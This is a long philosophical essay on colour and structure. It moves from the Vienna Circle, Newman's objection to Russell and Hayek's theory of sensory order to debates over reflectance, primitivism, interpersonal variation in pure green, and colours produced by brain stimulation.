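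Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to base all knowledge on logic and experience. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), he held that one can in principle rewrite every scientific statement so that it mentions only structure. He reasoned that science has to be the same for everyone, and that two people can compare only how their experiences are arranged, not the material of those experiences.

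Carnap's example was a map of the railways of Europe and Asia with no names and all the distances distorted. A traveller could still identify most stations by counting the lines that meet at each one and at its neighbours. If two stations remained indistinguishable, one could add the roads or the telephone lines. If no relation known to science distinguished them, there would be no scientific difference between them. Carnap treated the senses in the same way. He defined sight as the sense whose qualities vary in five dimensions, two for position in the visual field and three for colour. A person born blind could fully understand this definition.

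The method fails on the ring of four hues because every hue has two neighbours. Carnap would have needed further relations among colours to pick out green. He was probably entitled to expect some, since human colours differ in brightness and strength as well as in hue.

The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne accepted this account of physics but thought it left something out. He pointed out in *Physics and Psychics* that we detect long and short wavelengths by seeing red and blue, but that a machine could detect them instead, and physicists could then dispense with red and blue as sensory qualities. He thought the structures physicists describe must hold between things that have some inner character. In his view, every active individual in nature, down to atoms and particles, has qualities more or less like our colours and tastes. Physics is consistent with this view but gives no evidence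 for it, because physicists would leave out the qualities in the same way if only brains had them.

### Schlick's leaf

In "Form and Content", his 1932 lectures included in *Erkenntnistheoretische Schriften 1926–1936*, Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, extended the claim from science to all communication. He began by asking how a sentence differs from a label. Someone who understands "The ring is lying on the book" will also understand "The book is lying on the ring", although the words are the same and nobody has explained the new sentence. Only the arrangement has changed, so the arrangement must convey the fact. The material is irrelevant, and Schlick said that with an agreed code he could convey all of Shakespeare's plays by moving a chair around his room.

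Schlick then considered a green leaf on his desk. He could tell a listener that it was a yellowish green, bluer than the blotting paper and darker than a green he had seen the day before. These statements place the colour among other colours, but none of them would convey its greenness to someone born blind. Schlick used "structure" for what a description can convey and "content" for what has that structure, and he held that nobody can express content in any language.

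Schlick was willing to call the claim that content cannot be expressed a tautology, because to express a thing is to repeat its structure in another material. If he could move the green from his own mind into someone else's, that person would have the green itself and not a description of it.

That makes the statement hard to deny, but it also means that the statement cannot show that anything is content. Schlick needed a separate reason to think that the greenness of the leaf is content and not just structure that no one has managed to describe. His reason was that everyone knows one cannot explain a colour to a blind person. This is good evidence that descriptions fall short, but it does not show why.

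The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the undescribed part its current name, "qualia", in *Mind and the World-Order* (1929). He used the word for the recognisable characters of what is given in experience, such as the particular look of a green. The same quale can occur in more than one experience. Lewis distinguished a quale from a property of an object. Someone who judges that a leaf is green implies how it would look in other lights, and may be wrong. A person cannot be wrong in this way about a quale, because having one involves no such prediction. Lewis accused the critical realists of confusing the two in their account of "essences". He thought that qualia might differ between two people without anyone finding out, and that this would not hinder their knowledge of objects as long as both made the same distinctions.

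Schlick would have rejected even this much. He held that it is meaningless to say that two minds have the same content, or that one mind has the same content at different times. Lewis's position seems better to me. Someone who claims to recognise a green they saw yesterday may be mistaken, but it is hard to believe that the claim is meaningless. If Schlick was right, recognition can only be a matter of structure, and it is unclear what the content contributes.

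The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that psychologists could do without the private side of sensation. In "Concerning the Sensation Quality" (1922), he treated a sensation quality in terms of behaviour, by asking which stimuli an organism can tell apart and which it treats as alike. If a sensation also has something private in it, which Tolman later called "raw feels", one person cannot convey it to another, so it plays no part in the science. His proposal lets a psychologist study a pigeon's colour vision in the same way as a person's. It only restricts what psychologists investigate, and leaves open whether raw feels exist.

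### Newman's objection

Russell claimed that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman showed that anyone who knows only this knows almost nothing. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the whole of our knowledge is that some relation R gives the world the structure W, and that we know nothing about R except that it exists.
2. We can draw W as a map, with a dot for each thing in the world and a line between two dots wherever R holds.
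3. Take any collection with as many members as the map has dots, and pair the members with the dots in any way at all.
4. Define a relation S that holds between two members exactly when a line joins their dots. In Russell's own logic any set of pairs counts as a relation, so S exists.
5. The collection then has the structure W with respect to S.

The claim in the first step is therefore true of every collection of the right size, so we learn from it only how many things the world contains.

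Four pebbles, *a*, *α*, *b* and *β*, are enough to show this. We can stipulate that *a* goes with *α*, *α* with *b*, *b* with *β*, and *β* with *a*, and that no other two go together. If we pair red with *a*, yellow with *α*, green with *b* and blue with *β*, the pebbles share the structure of the four hues, even if they are all grey and lie in a heap. Four pebbles form six pairs, so there are 2^6 = 64 ways to choose which pairs go together, and three of these produce a ring. Saying that *some* relation arranges the pebbles in a ring therefore adds nothing to saying that there are four of them.

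Newman had an answer to the obvious reply that "goes with" is only a list and not a real relation. He accepted that some relations are fictitious in this sense, but he could easily replace them with real ones. Here, two pebbles go together exactly when their names come from different alphabets, one Latin and one Greek. This is a real relation, though a trivial one, and it puts the pebbles in the same ring. Newman's own example had one Latin letter and three Greek ones, which gave a star instead of a ring.

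Newman argued that Russell could not simply require R to be an important relation rather than a trivial one. Russell claimed to know nothing about the relations between unperceived events except which events they connect, and that leaves no way to compare their importance. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

### Russell's concession and the repair

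Russell answered in a letter of 24 April 1928, printed by Grattan-Guinness (2012) in *Logic, Topology and Physics*. He conceded that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and said he was somewhat ashamed at not having noticed this himself. He added that he had not really meant them, and that he had always assumed the physical world is continuous in space and time with the world of percepts.

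Landini thinks Russell conceded less than this suggests. Russell remarked in brackets that a statement about the number of things in the world is not quite trivial if the number is finite. Landini believes he meant "not finite". In the kind of series Russell used to construct points in space and time, the number of members fixes the order only if that number is finite. Russell had assumed infinitely many events, so on this reading his theory had already avoided the objection as he understood it.

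Landini admits that the typed letter, which Russell corrected by hand, shows no sign of a missing word. The remark also makes sense as it stands, since learning exactly how many events there are would be informative. Newman's objection would apply even if the world were infinite. An infinite collection can be put into every order its size allows, so it is still trivial to say that one of those orders exists.

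Newman suggested a repair: admit that we know at least one relation directly, which he called "causal proximity". It holds between events that are next to each other or overlap, and we first meet it among our own percepts. The claim that unperceived events have the structure W with respect to causal proximity is substantial and could be false. Russell adopted a similar solution in *Human Knowledge* (1948), though Grattan-Guinness notes that he did not mention Newman. Russell wrote that the relation that orders space-time must come from experience. His candidates were contiguity, which we know from sight and touch, and compresence, which holds between qualities that one person experiences at the same time.

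Carnap had seen the danger himself. He restricted his system to "founded" relations, those that correspond to something a person can experience, and proposed to count "founded" as a basic concept of logic. That is hard to accept, because logic is supposed to apply to any subject matter and gives no reason to prefer one set of pairs to another.

The dispute returned in the 1970s, when the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument against the idea that even an ideal theory might be false. According to Landini, G. H. Merrill replied that the terms of a physical theory must stand for physical properties and relations, which an arbitrary set of things does not supply. Putnam thought only the theory itself could determine which relations count as physical, and Landini calls the result a stalemate.

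The repair seems to me the right response, but Newman pointed out a drawback. Anyone who knows what causal proximity is knows something about the unperceived world besides its structure. Someone like Nunn could then fairly ask why we should not know other things about it too, such as the quality of green.

The objection barely affects statements about how colours are ordered in experience, because people know what it is for one colour to look like another. It does affect the claim that the brain has the structure of colours, because any four nerve cells have the structure of the four hues under some relation. To make an informative claim, a physiologist must name the relation, such as responding to some of the same lights, and then find out whether it holds between the cells.

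### Hayek's sorting machines

The economist Friedrich Hayek proposed that a colour's quality consists entirely of its place in a system of relations. In the preface to *The Sensory Order* (1952), he says he first sketched the theory as a student more than thirty years earlier, after reading psychology in Vienna in 1919 and 1920. Mach had influenced him most. Hayek came to think that Mach's account of how perception is organised made Mach's "elements" unnecessary. If a green owes all its effects to its relations with other sensations, there is no need to suppose that it also has a character of its own.

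Hayek supported this by asking what a scientist could want to know about a sensory quality. A totally colour-blind scientist can investigate how other people sort colours, which colours they find similar and which they confuse. Hayek argued that every intelligible question about colours is of this kind, because people can communicate only the differences between sensory qualities. For example, to find out whether someone is colour-blind, we ask whether red looks different from green to them, not how red looks in itself.

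Hayek discussed a passage by C. E. K. Mees about a scientist, deaf from birth, who watches a violinist. The scientist discovers the vibrations of the strings and the changes in air pressure, and eventually works out the forms of musical composition. Mees concluded that the scientist would still lack the "absolute truth" about music. Hayek answered that working out these forms would take more than physics, because the scientist would have to find out which vibrations musicians treat as the same note, which notes they treat as similar and which combinations they prefer. A theory of music is about these relations, and a deaf person could learn it.

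Hayek could also explain, without appealing to inexpressible content, why description fails a blind person. A single glance at a few colours presents more distinctions than anyone could list, so a description always leaves some out. On this view, the blind person is missing further distinctions of the same kind as those the description supplied. This is an alternative to Schlick's explanation, and the failure of description does not decide between them, since both start from it.

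But his argument proves less than he wanted. He allowed that qualities may have attributes that a deaf person cannot learn about, and denied only that such attributes could ever raise a scientific problem. A few paragraphs later he concluded that all the attributes of sensory qualities are relations to other qualities. This much stronger claim does not follow, because something may exist even if nobody can ask a scientific question about it.

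Hayek recognised that describing colours by their relations to other colours never connects them to anything but colours. To connect them with physics, he distinguished the physical order of stimuli, the neural order of impulses in the nerve fibres and the mental order of sensations. He held that the neural and mental orders share a structure. By "structure" he meant a pattern of connections, like that of a net of rubber threads, which stays the same however much the net stretches or crumples, as long as no thread breaks and no new knot forms. He did not mean that the brain contains a picture of colour space. He went on to say that the two orders are identical. If a sensation has no attributes except its relations, nothing distinguishes it from the neural event in the same position.

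The nervous system creates this order by classifying impulses. Hayek explained classification with the example of a machine that sorts balls of different sizes. It always drops balls with diameters of 16, 18, 28, 31, 32 and 40 millimetres into receptacle A, and those of 17, 22, 30 and 35 millimetres into receptacle B. The balls in A have nothing in common that separates them from the rest, except that the machine puts them there. He compared this with a simplified telephone exchange, in which several incoming wires ring the same bell, and with the machines that sorted punched cards for statisticians.

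Metamers resemble the balls in receptacle A. The comparison is not exact, because matching surfaces do share something one can calculate, the cone responses they produce. But nobody would think of calculating those without knowing about the cones.

Sorting things into separate boxes does not yet give an order in which some colours are closer than others. For this Hayek needed "multiple classification", in which a single event belongs to several classes at once. A small exchange with four bells shows how it could work:

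| Incoming signal | Bells that it rings |
|---|---|
| Red | 1 and 4 |
| Yellow | 1 and 2 |
| Green | 2 and 3 |
| Blue | 3 and 4 |

Two signals count as neighbours if they ring a bell in common. Red and yellow share bell 1, yellow and green share bell 2, green and blue share bell 3, and blue and red share bell 4. Red and green share no bell, and neither do yellow and blue. The signals therefore form the same circle in the exchange as the hues do, although they may not resemble one another before they arrive.

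This is a better example of structure than the pebbles, because the signals actually cause the bells to ring. Hayek's theory avoids Newman's objection for the same reason. It specifies that the relation is cause and effect, and physiologists can test whether the effects of different impulses overlap as it requires.

Hayek also avoided a weakness in strict behaviourism, which equates discrimination with outward behaviour and so implies that a person who silently notices that two greens differ has not distinguished them. Hayek counted everything an impulse causes inside the nervous system among its effects, including the further impulses it helps to start. Green need not produce any single outward response, since what a person does about a green leaf depends on what else is going on.

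Nobody would say that the exchange sees green when bells 2 and 3 ring. Hayek could reply that four bells supply far too few relations, and that a signal in a human brain has effects on memory, attention, feeling and action that no simple machine reproduces. He could add that seeing green seems simple only because nobody can survey all these effects at once. This reply is fair, but it assumes that more relations of the same kind would eventually amount to the quality. I do not think he gave a reason for this beyond his claim that there is nothing else to explain. He explained much better how colours could get their order from the nervous system even if the things outside are not ordered that way.

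### What still needs a place

Schlick described what happens when he telephones someone to say that a green maple leaf is lying on his desk and asks them to fetch it. Light from the leaf affects his eyes, impulses travel to his brain, and he makes a judgement and says it aloud. The sound becomes a changing current in the wire and then sound again, and the listener's nerves respond. The listener then walks into the room and sees the leaf. Schlick held that the sounds, the currents, the nervous processes and the judgement all express the same fact, because they have the same logical structure. He added that the mental events have no precedence over the others logically.

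A structure can therefore be in many places at once, as a song is both in the sheet music and on the record. The structure of what Schlick saw may be in the leaf, in his nerves and in his report.

This works well for the pattern that a green leaf makes against a brown desk, but less well for the relations among the hues. Hayek argued that the physical order of stimuli does not match the order of sensations, and the hues that form a ring when seen form a row when arranged by wavelength. Newman's argument implies that some relation will arrange the corresponding surfaces in a ring too. But the relation that does so in the right way is having similar effects on human cones and nerves, and one cannot state it without mentioning the organism. The boundary between leaf and desk exists before the light reaches the eye, but no one has shown that the ring of hues does.

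The quality does not travel along the chain as the structure does. Nothing in the telephone wire turns green when Schlick says "green", and his listener does not see the green until the leaf is in view. So only the quality seems to need a single place, and the people who agreed about structure disagreed about where that might be. Russell put the quality in the brain, because he thought percepts are the only events whose qualities we know. Hartshorne thought qualities of some sort are everywhere in nature. Schlick would have rejected the question, since any answer would have to describe content. Hayek thought that once the relations are in place, there is nothing left to locate. He can be right only if two people whose colours stand in all the same relations must experience green in the same way.

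## Does the leaf's physical nature settle its colour?

Suppose someone writes down everything physics can describe about a leaf's surface, without using a colour word. If the leaf's physical nature settles its colour, that description determines that the leaf is green, just as a room's measurements determine its floor area. Many philosophers who believe this identify green with something in the description. Others hold that the leaf is green but that the description omits its greenness, and a few hold that nothing is green.

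### Colours as types of reflectance

In *Color realism and color science*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) reached their theory by elimination. The leaf itself looks green, so they searched for a property of its surface. A tomato does not seem to change colour when carried from a sunny garden into an electrically lit kitchen, so the property must stay the same when the lighting changes. The visual system must also be able to recover it from the responses of three types of cone. The light leaving the surface varies with the lighting, but reflectance meets all three conditions fairly well.

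Metamers look the same but have different reflectances, so Byrne and Hilbert identify each colour with a type of reflectance rather than a single reflectance. They would have needed types even without metamers, since a lime and a lettuce are both green but don't reflect light in exactly the same way. Green is a broad type, and an exact shade of green is a narrower type within it. In *Objectivist Reductionism*, Byrne and Hilbert (2019) accept the odd consequence that the most specific colours are single reflectances and that nobody can see them.

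A physicist with no interest in people would have no reason to group a surface with its metamers. Byrne and Hilbert grant this, but deny that it makes colours subjective, because rubies would have had the same type of reflectance if humans had never evolved. They seem right about that. Similarly, only children care which stones a child can lift, but those stones would weigh the same if there were no children.

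A green traffic light owes its colour mostly to the light it emits, so reflectance alone can't explain it. Byrne and Hilbert therefore replace reflectance with "productance", which is all the light leaving a surface divided by the light falling on it. Suppose a lamp reflects a fifth of the incoming light at some wavelength and adds 30 units of its own. Under 100 units of illumination its productance is (20 + 30) ÷ 100 = 0.5, and under 10 units it is (2 + 30) ÷ 10 = 3.2. The figure depends on the illumination chosen for the calculation, but not on the light actually falling on the lamp. For an opaque surface that emits no light, productance equals reflectance.

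### What makes a reflectance greenish

The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) that no theory of this kind can account for the relations among hues. Every orange looks both reddish and yellowish, while some yellows look neither reddish nor greenish. He reasoned that if hues were physical properties, one should be able to divide them into pure and mixed ones in purely physical terms, but he knew of nothing outside nervous systems that divides in this way. Similarity between hues raises the same problem. Purple looks more like blue than like green, but Byrne and Hilbert agree that typical reflectance curves for the three colours show no obvious sign of this.

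They answer that seeing a hue means seeing an object as having certain proportions of four "hue-magnitudes", which they call R, Y, G and B. An object that looks orange, for example, looks as if it has perhaps 60% R and 40% Y. They define the magnitudes by the light that the object would reflect if the illumination had equal energy at every wavelength:

- It has some R if that light would stimulate the L cones more than the M cones, and some G if it would stimulate the M cones more.
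- It has some Y if the L and M responses together would exceed the S response, and some B if the S response would exceed the other two together.

The larger the difference, the more of the magnitude the object has. Purple things have both R and B, and blue things have a great deal of B, so they share a magnitude that many green things lack. A pure green thing has only G. The magnitudes are physical because they concern only how a surface would reflect light and how strongly that light would stimulate a certain kind of cone.

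Two surfaces that look the same can differ more in reflectance than two surfaces of different hues, as the four-band example used earlier for metamers shows. Surface A, with reflectances (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1), looks exactly like surface C, with (0.1, 0.55, 0, 0.6), although the differences between them add up to 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25. A surface D, with (0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3), differs from A by only 0.4 in total, about a third as much. But D's M response is 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 2.2 and its L response is 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.3, so D has some R and falls on the opposite side of the red–green division from A, which has some G.

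The definition is incomplete because Byrne and Hilbert do not say how much G equals a given amount of Y. A rectangle's height can be stated as a share of its height plus its width because both can be measured in centimetres, but G and Y come from different comparisons among the cones. For surface A, M exceeds L by 0.5, and L and M together exceed S by 5.0. If the two differences count equally, A is 9% green and 91% yellow. If the first counts ten times as much as the second, A is half green and half yellow. The cone weights are invented, so neither figure describes a real leaf, but with real cones someone must still decide how much each difference counts, and the only apparent way to decide is to ask people how things look.

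The formulas are also too simple. They place the pure hues where simple differences between cone responses are zero, but people see them elsewhere, as *Sex and vision II* reports. In 2019 Byrne and Hilbert described their model of how colours look as an oversimplification at best. A more complicated formula might be more accurate, and it would be just as physical.

Their other reply to Hardin, which does not depend on the formulas, is that two things can be alike in one respect and unlike in another. Peter Parker is more like Clark Kent than like Bruce Wayne, because Parker and Kent work for newspapers and Wayne is a billionaire. Spiderman is more like Batman than like Superman, because he and Batman are men in animal costumes and Superman is an alien. It does not follow that Clark Kent is not Superman. Similarly, orange could be a type of reflectance even if it is no more like red than like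 blue in the respects that interest physicists.

This is logically correct, but anyone who relies on it still has to say in what respect orange is like red. Cutter (2015), in *Sensory Experience and the Sensible Qualities*, discusses a version of the problem for single shades. Two things that share a shade are alike because they share it. But if having a shade is just having one of a list of reflectances, sharing it should not make things alike. Being either a cat or a chair does not make a cat and a chair alike. The reflectance theorist can answer that surfaces A and C share more than membership of a list, since both give an M response of 2.8 and an L response of 2.3 in even light, which is a real likeness, though nobody would find it without first studying the cones.

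### A green that physics leaves out

Primitivists avoid the mismatch by denying that green is a reflectance. They hold that it is a property of the leaf's surface in its own right, which physics does not describe. John Campbell defended such a view in "A Simple View of Colour" (1993), holding that seeing a colour shows us what the colour is, and that a leaf's green is what gives the leaf its disposition to look green. Nunn's position is similar, but he attributed many such qualities to each thing.

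Keith Allen defended the ordinary way of thinking on which the view rests. The philosopher Gareth Evans had argued that nobody can conceive of an object having, in the dark, exactly the redness we see, because anyone who tries merely imagines seeing the object. In *The Mind-Independence of Colour*, Allen (2007) replied that we can think of a property as existing unseen if we can distinguish it from the ways it appears. We do this with shape when we see that a tilted penny is round. Allen thinks we also do it with colour, because we see a thing's colour as staying the same while the light on it changes.

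Allen later called his position naive realism. It holds that in ordinary seeing we are aware of the colours of things themselves, and that this awareness explains what our experiences are like. Mizrahi (2022) quotes his statement that colours have explanatory priority over colour experiences. On this view, an experience of green is the way it is because the leaf is green.

A primitivist can accept that green looks like turquoise without finding the likeness in their reflectances. But a primitive green, like Nunn's, seems to have no effect on the light or the cones. Campbell answered that explanations at different levels need not compete. A peg fails to go through a hole because it is too wide, and this remains true even if someone traces all the forces between the atoms. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can work out a primitive green from a reflectance the way they could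 work out the peg's width from the positions of its atoms.

Cutter, who defends a similar position, models his solution on theories of mind that descend from Russell's account of physics. If physics leaves out the inner nature of things, colour could be part of that nature, though this does not show that it is. Byrne and Hilbert think nobody has a reason to posit such a property if colour can be identified with reflectance, so the case for primitivism depends heavily on the case against their theory.

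Hardin concluded from the mismatch that leaves are not green, and neither is anything else. This view, eliminativism, is easy to confuse with the claim that colours are in the brain. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki wrote that the nervous system constructs colour as a property of the brain, but brain tissue does not have the colours of tomatoes and leaves. Byrne and Hilbert therefore compare the more defensible form of eliminativism to disbelief in witches, the view that there are no witches anywhere. Hardin still accepts that people have experiences of green, and he holds that their nervous systems explain why these experiences are related as they are.

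The usefulness of colour words is not evidence against Hardin. People who used "green" to track a type of reflectance, but mistook that type for a simple quality, would find ripe fruit just as well. Hardin does have to say that people are misled in one respect by almost everything they see. Byrne and Hilbert call this a coherent possibility but argue that it needs better support than the mismatch provides.

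### Changing the light and the surroundings

Colour constancy, the tendency of things to keep their apparent colour as the light changes, is the main evidence that colours belong to objects. In *Color constancy in real-world settings*, Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024) asked sixteen people to bring a familiar object, such as a scarf or a toy (one person brought two). The experimenters took the objects away, and the participants then chose from memory, among 1,600 colour chips, the one that best matched their object. They did this in rooms lit by daylight through either plain windows or one of four coloured filters, with a separate session for each light, spread over several weeks.

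A score of 100% meant that a person chose the same chip under a filter as in plain daylight. A score of 0% meant that they chose a chip that, under the filter, sent the eye the same light as the original chip had in daylight. The mean score was 93.9% and the median 99.2%. Earlier experiments, many using flat patches on a screen, had produced figures from 15% to 80%. The remaining errors were about as large as those people make when remembering a colour under unchanged light.

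These results count against identifying an object's colour with the light that reaches the eye from it. They fit the reflectance theory and primitivism equally well. Hardin can also accept them, since people may keep track of reflectance without seeing it as it is. Each participant served as their own standard, so the experiment does not show that two people see the same shade. Someone could also have scored well by remembering where their scarf's colour came among the other colours, because the same light fell on all the chips.

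Metamers made little difference in practice. Gegenfurtner and colleagues searched 11,302 measured surfaces for ones that would match a chosen chip under one of their lights but not under another. They found none for eight of the seventeen objects. They found the most, 42, for a green scarf.

In older experiments reviewed in the same article, people asked to make two patches in different lights look the same showed less constancy than people asked to make them look as if they came from the same paper. Observers can evidently notice that the paper's appearance has changed and still see that the paper has not. Allen's distinction between a colour and the way it appears explains this well.

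Surroundings affect apparent colour even when the light stays the same. A surface that looks brown against a light background looks orange against a dark one, and no surface looks brown unless something lighter is in view. In a display known as neon colour spreading, a white region looks pink because of the coloured lines near it. If an object's colour is its type of reflectance, changing the background cannot change the object's colour.

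Byrne and Hilbert class neon spreading as an illusion and treat brown as a colour that people can see only in certain conditions, just as a thermostat needs the right setting to detect that a room is cold, even though the cold does not depend on the setting. This is a good answer for brown, because a surface that reflects a tenth of a bright light sends the eye as much light as one that reflects half of a light one-fifth as strong. The visual system can tell the two apart only by comparing them with other surfaces, so a dark background gives it too little information. The answer is less convincing for small shifts between ordinary backgrounds. A leaf can look slightly different against sky and against soil, and neither background is clearly the one that shows its true shade.

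In February 2015 a photograph of a dress divided people all over the world, with some seeing the dress as blue and black and others as white and gold. A common explanation is that viewers made different assumptions about the light in the photograph. Someone who takes the dress to be in bluish shadow discounts the blue and sees white, while someone who takes it to be in warm light sees blue. Gegenfurtner and colleagues suggest that the picture caused an uproar because people so rarely disagree about the colours of ordinary things.

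The dress is weak evidence against the reflectance theory. In daylight it was blue and black, so the people who saw white and gold in the photograph were mistaken. The photograph lacked most of the cues people normally use to judge the light. A disagreement that persisted in good light, with those cues available, would be much harder for the theory to explain.

### Fifty people and one green

Observers do disagree in this way about pure green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Hurvich and colleagues tested fifty people with normal colour vision in 1968, using light of a single wavelength at a time. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, reproduces Ned Block's table of the results:

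| Wavelength chosen as pure green (nanometres) | 490 | 500 | 503 | 507 | 513 | 517 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Only fifteen people made the most popular choice. The extremes here are 27 nanometres apart, and according to Byrne and Hilbert, a light 15 nanometres from a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Hansen also cites a survey by Rolf Kuehni in which choices of pure green ran from 490 to 555 nanometres. Choices of pure blue went up to 495 and choices of pure yellow went down to 544, so one person's pure green can be another's pure blue or pure yellow. Kuehni's ranges combine several experiments, so differences in method may explain part of the spread.

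Careless answers are unlikely to explain all of it. In *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* (2025), participants moved a pointer round a circle of hues to the point where, for example, a yellow was neither reddish nor greenish. The researchers averaged eight such settings for each hue, which reduces the effect of a single mistake.

Some causes of the variation are known. The lens of the eye yellows with age, and people differ in the yellow pigment over the centre of the retina. A study of fifty men found that they fell into two groups by how they matched colours, and traced the difference to two forms of the gene for the L-cone pigment. The two forms produce pigments whose peak sensitivities are 5 nanometres apart. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the mix of pigments also differs between men and women.

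But the visual system apparently adjusts to the yellow pigment that filters light in the eye. *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery* (2010) compared nine observers' colour choices at the centre of vision and 8 degrees away from it, where there is much less of this pigment. The observers differed widely from one another, yet each made nearly the same choices in both places, so pigment alone is unlikely to explain why people differ. Experience can also alter colour choices. In *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations* (2024), practice at telling similar colours apart shifted the hue that one of two groups chose as pure red.

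Hansen sets out the argument that philosophers have built on findings like these. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Observers with normal colour vision disagree about which light or chip is pure green.
2. There is no good reason to say that one of them is right and the others wrong, so either all are right or none is.
3. It is implausible that none is right.
4. All are therefore right, and their judgements must be compatible in spite of appearances.

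Hardin accepts the second step and rejects the third. The second step is well supported, since choosing a correct observer would mean preferring one form of a gene, one age of lens or one history of practice. Byrne and Hilbert point out that the argument is also a problem for primitivists who hold that each surface has a single colour, because it does not depend on identifying green with a reflectance.

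### Somebody is right, but nobody knows who

Byrne and Hilbert reject the second step, and they allow for facts about colour that nobody can know. They accept that, on their view, many people are slightly wrong about exact shades. They compare this with aniseikonia, a fairly common eye condition in which the two eyes form images of different sizes. People with it misjudge whether a surface faces them squarely, but nobody concludes from this that surfaces have no orientation.

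They answer the objection that we have no reason to call any particular chip pure green by comparing us to a detective, who can know that someone committed a murder without having a clear suspect. But the detective has a body as evidence of the murder. Our only evidence that some chip is pure green is that chips look pure green to people, and those people disagree about which chips are.

The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente objected that nobody has any idea what fact could make one observer right. Byrne and Hilbert reply that "craggy" stands for some shape that mountains have, even though nobody can state that shape exactly in geometrical terms. Their example is a fair reason not to demand an exact formula for green, but it gives little support to the idea that green has an exact boundary, because most people would say that a borderline mountain is neither clearly craggy nor clearly not.

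Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, allow that there might be an especially well-calibrated perceiver, to whom things would look blue exactly when they were blue. They do not say what would calibrate such a perceiver. Evolution seems unlikely to have calibrated one to within a few nanometres, since an animal can find fruit and leaves no matter which of the lights in Block's table looks pure green to it.

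Observers disagree about colour categories as well as exact shades. In *Ensemble percepts of colored targets among distractors are influenced by hue similarity* (2024), observers sorted hues into named categories. On a hue circle of 360 degrees, the border between green and blue fell at 155 degrees for one observer and at about 192 for another, so hues between those points were green to one and blue to the other.

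Part of that spread may come from people using colour words differently. Gómez-Torrente built a theory on this possibility. Water at 35 degrees can be hot by one person's standard and not by another's, and both can be right about the same temperature. He thought that two people might likewise apply "bluish" from different points on the same scale of hues. Hansen objected that people whose scales agreed could not disagree about which of two lights is greener, as they apparently can, though he had no experiment that tested this directly. Hansen later suggested that "greener" might work like "bigger", which one person applies mainly by height and another mainly by weight. This may reconcile what people say, but they also differ when they only have to adjust lights until they match, a task in which the meaning of "green" does not matter.

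### Many colours, or colours for someone

Colour pluralists hold that all the observers are right and that the chip has all the colours they see. Hansen counts Allen, Mark Kalderon and Mizrahi among the pluralists. Gómez-Torrente objected that nothing can be both pure green and bluish green. Kalderon answers that the colours belong to different families, and that only colours in the same family exclude each other. Similarly, a house can be in both a postal district and a voting district, but not in two postal districts.

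Pluralism requires very little change to the reflectance theory. Every surface belongs to infinitely many types of reflectance, and Byrne and Hilbert already use this fact to explain how goldfish and people can both be right about the colours of the same things. They do not extend the explanation to two people, because they assume that no chip is both pure green and bluish green. But people with different L-cone pigments also sort reflectances into slightly different types. If a difference in cones lets the goldfish and the human both be right, it is hard to see why a smaller difference should make one of two people wrong.

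Primitivism is harder to defend, because a primitivist must say the chip has an extra quality for every kind of visual system, including those that have not yet evolved. None of these qualities appears in the physical description, and each observer sees only one of them at a time.

According to Cohen's relationalism, the chip is pure green for one observer and bluish green for another. Byrne and Hilbert ask why a theory of colour should mention perceivers when a theory of shape need not. Square things are disposed to look square, but nobody concludes that being square is a disposition to look square. One answer is that people who disagree about a shape can measure it to find out who is wrong, whereas people who disagree about pure green can only look again.

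Gómez-Torrente thought it false that a light would stop being pure green if his eyes were slightly different, and thought that relationalism implies it. A relationalist can reply that the light would stop being pure green for him without itself changing, just as a coat stops being the right size for a child who grows. The result of the colour practice fits this reply well, since the participants' judgements changed although the red things did not.

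Relationalists need to leave room for mistakes. If a chip's colour were relative to an observer at a single moment, no one could set the pointer wrongly, and researchers would have no reason to average eight settings. Relationalists must therefore make colour relative to an observer's settled way of seeing, which any one judgement may fail to match.

With that correction, relationalism and pluralism agree about the physical facts. Both hold that the leaf's reflectance determines which colour it has once a visual system is specified, and the evidence gives no reason to single out one human visual system as the standard. Most people agree that an ordinary leaf is green because it is well inside the range of green for each of them, but how yellowish a green it is depends on the viewer's eyes and brain.

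## Can the brain produce colour without a coloured object?

The quality of seeing green might depend on the brain alone, whatever determines the colour of a leaf. People can see colours with nothing of that colour in view, as in after-images and the flash from a blow to the eye, but both of these start in the retina. Surgeons and researchers have since passed current through the cortex, studied people with cortical damage, supplied genes that a retina lacked from birth, and aimed light at single cones.

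### Colours from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes leave electrodes on the surface of an epileptic patient's brain for several days to find out where seizures begin. In "Perception Matches Selectivity in the Human Anterior Color Center" (2008), Murphey, Yoshor and Beauchamp tested a patient who had an electrode over a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain. Scans had shown that this patch responded more to coloured pictures than to grey ones. Of the colours the patient was shown, blue-purple produced the largest responses at the electrode. The researchers then passed current through the electrode with no picture in view, and the patient saw blue-purple.

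The patient saw the hue to which the patch responded most, which a general disturbance of the visual system would not explain. But this was one electrode in one patient, and current also affects the areas connected to the patch, so the result does not show that activity in the patch is enough by itself to produce colour.

Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, electrically stimulated a patient's cortex while he looked at objects. Stimulating sites that responded most to colour made him see "rainbows", and stimulating a nearby area that responded most to faces made him see a face. Both seemed to lie over the object, which otherwise looked the same to him. He saw the colours out in the room although their cause was in his brain, much as Weir Mitchell's patient felt a hand where there was none. But the rainbows did not look like the object's own colour, so the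 study did not reproduce the experience of seeing a coloured object.

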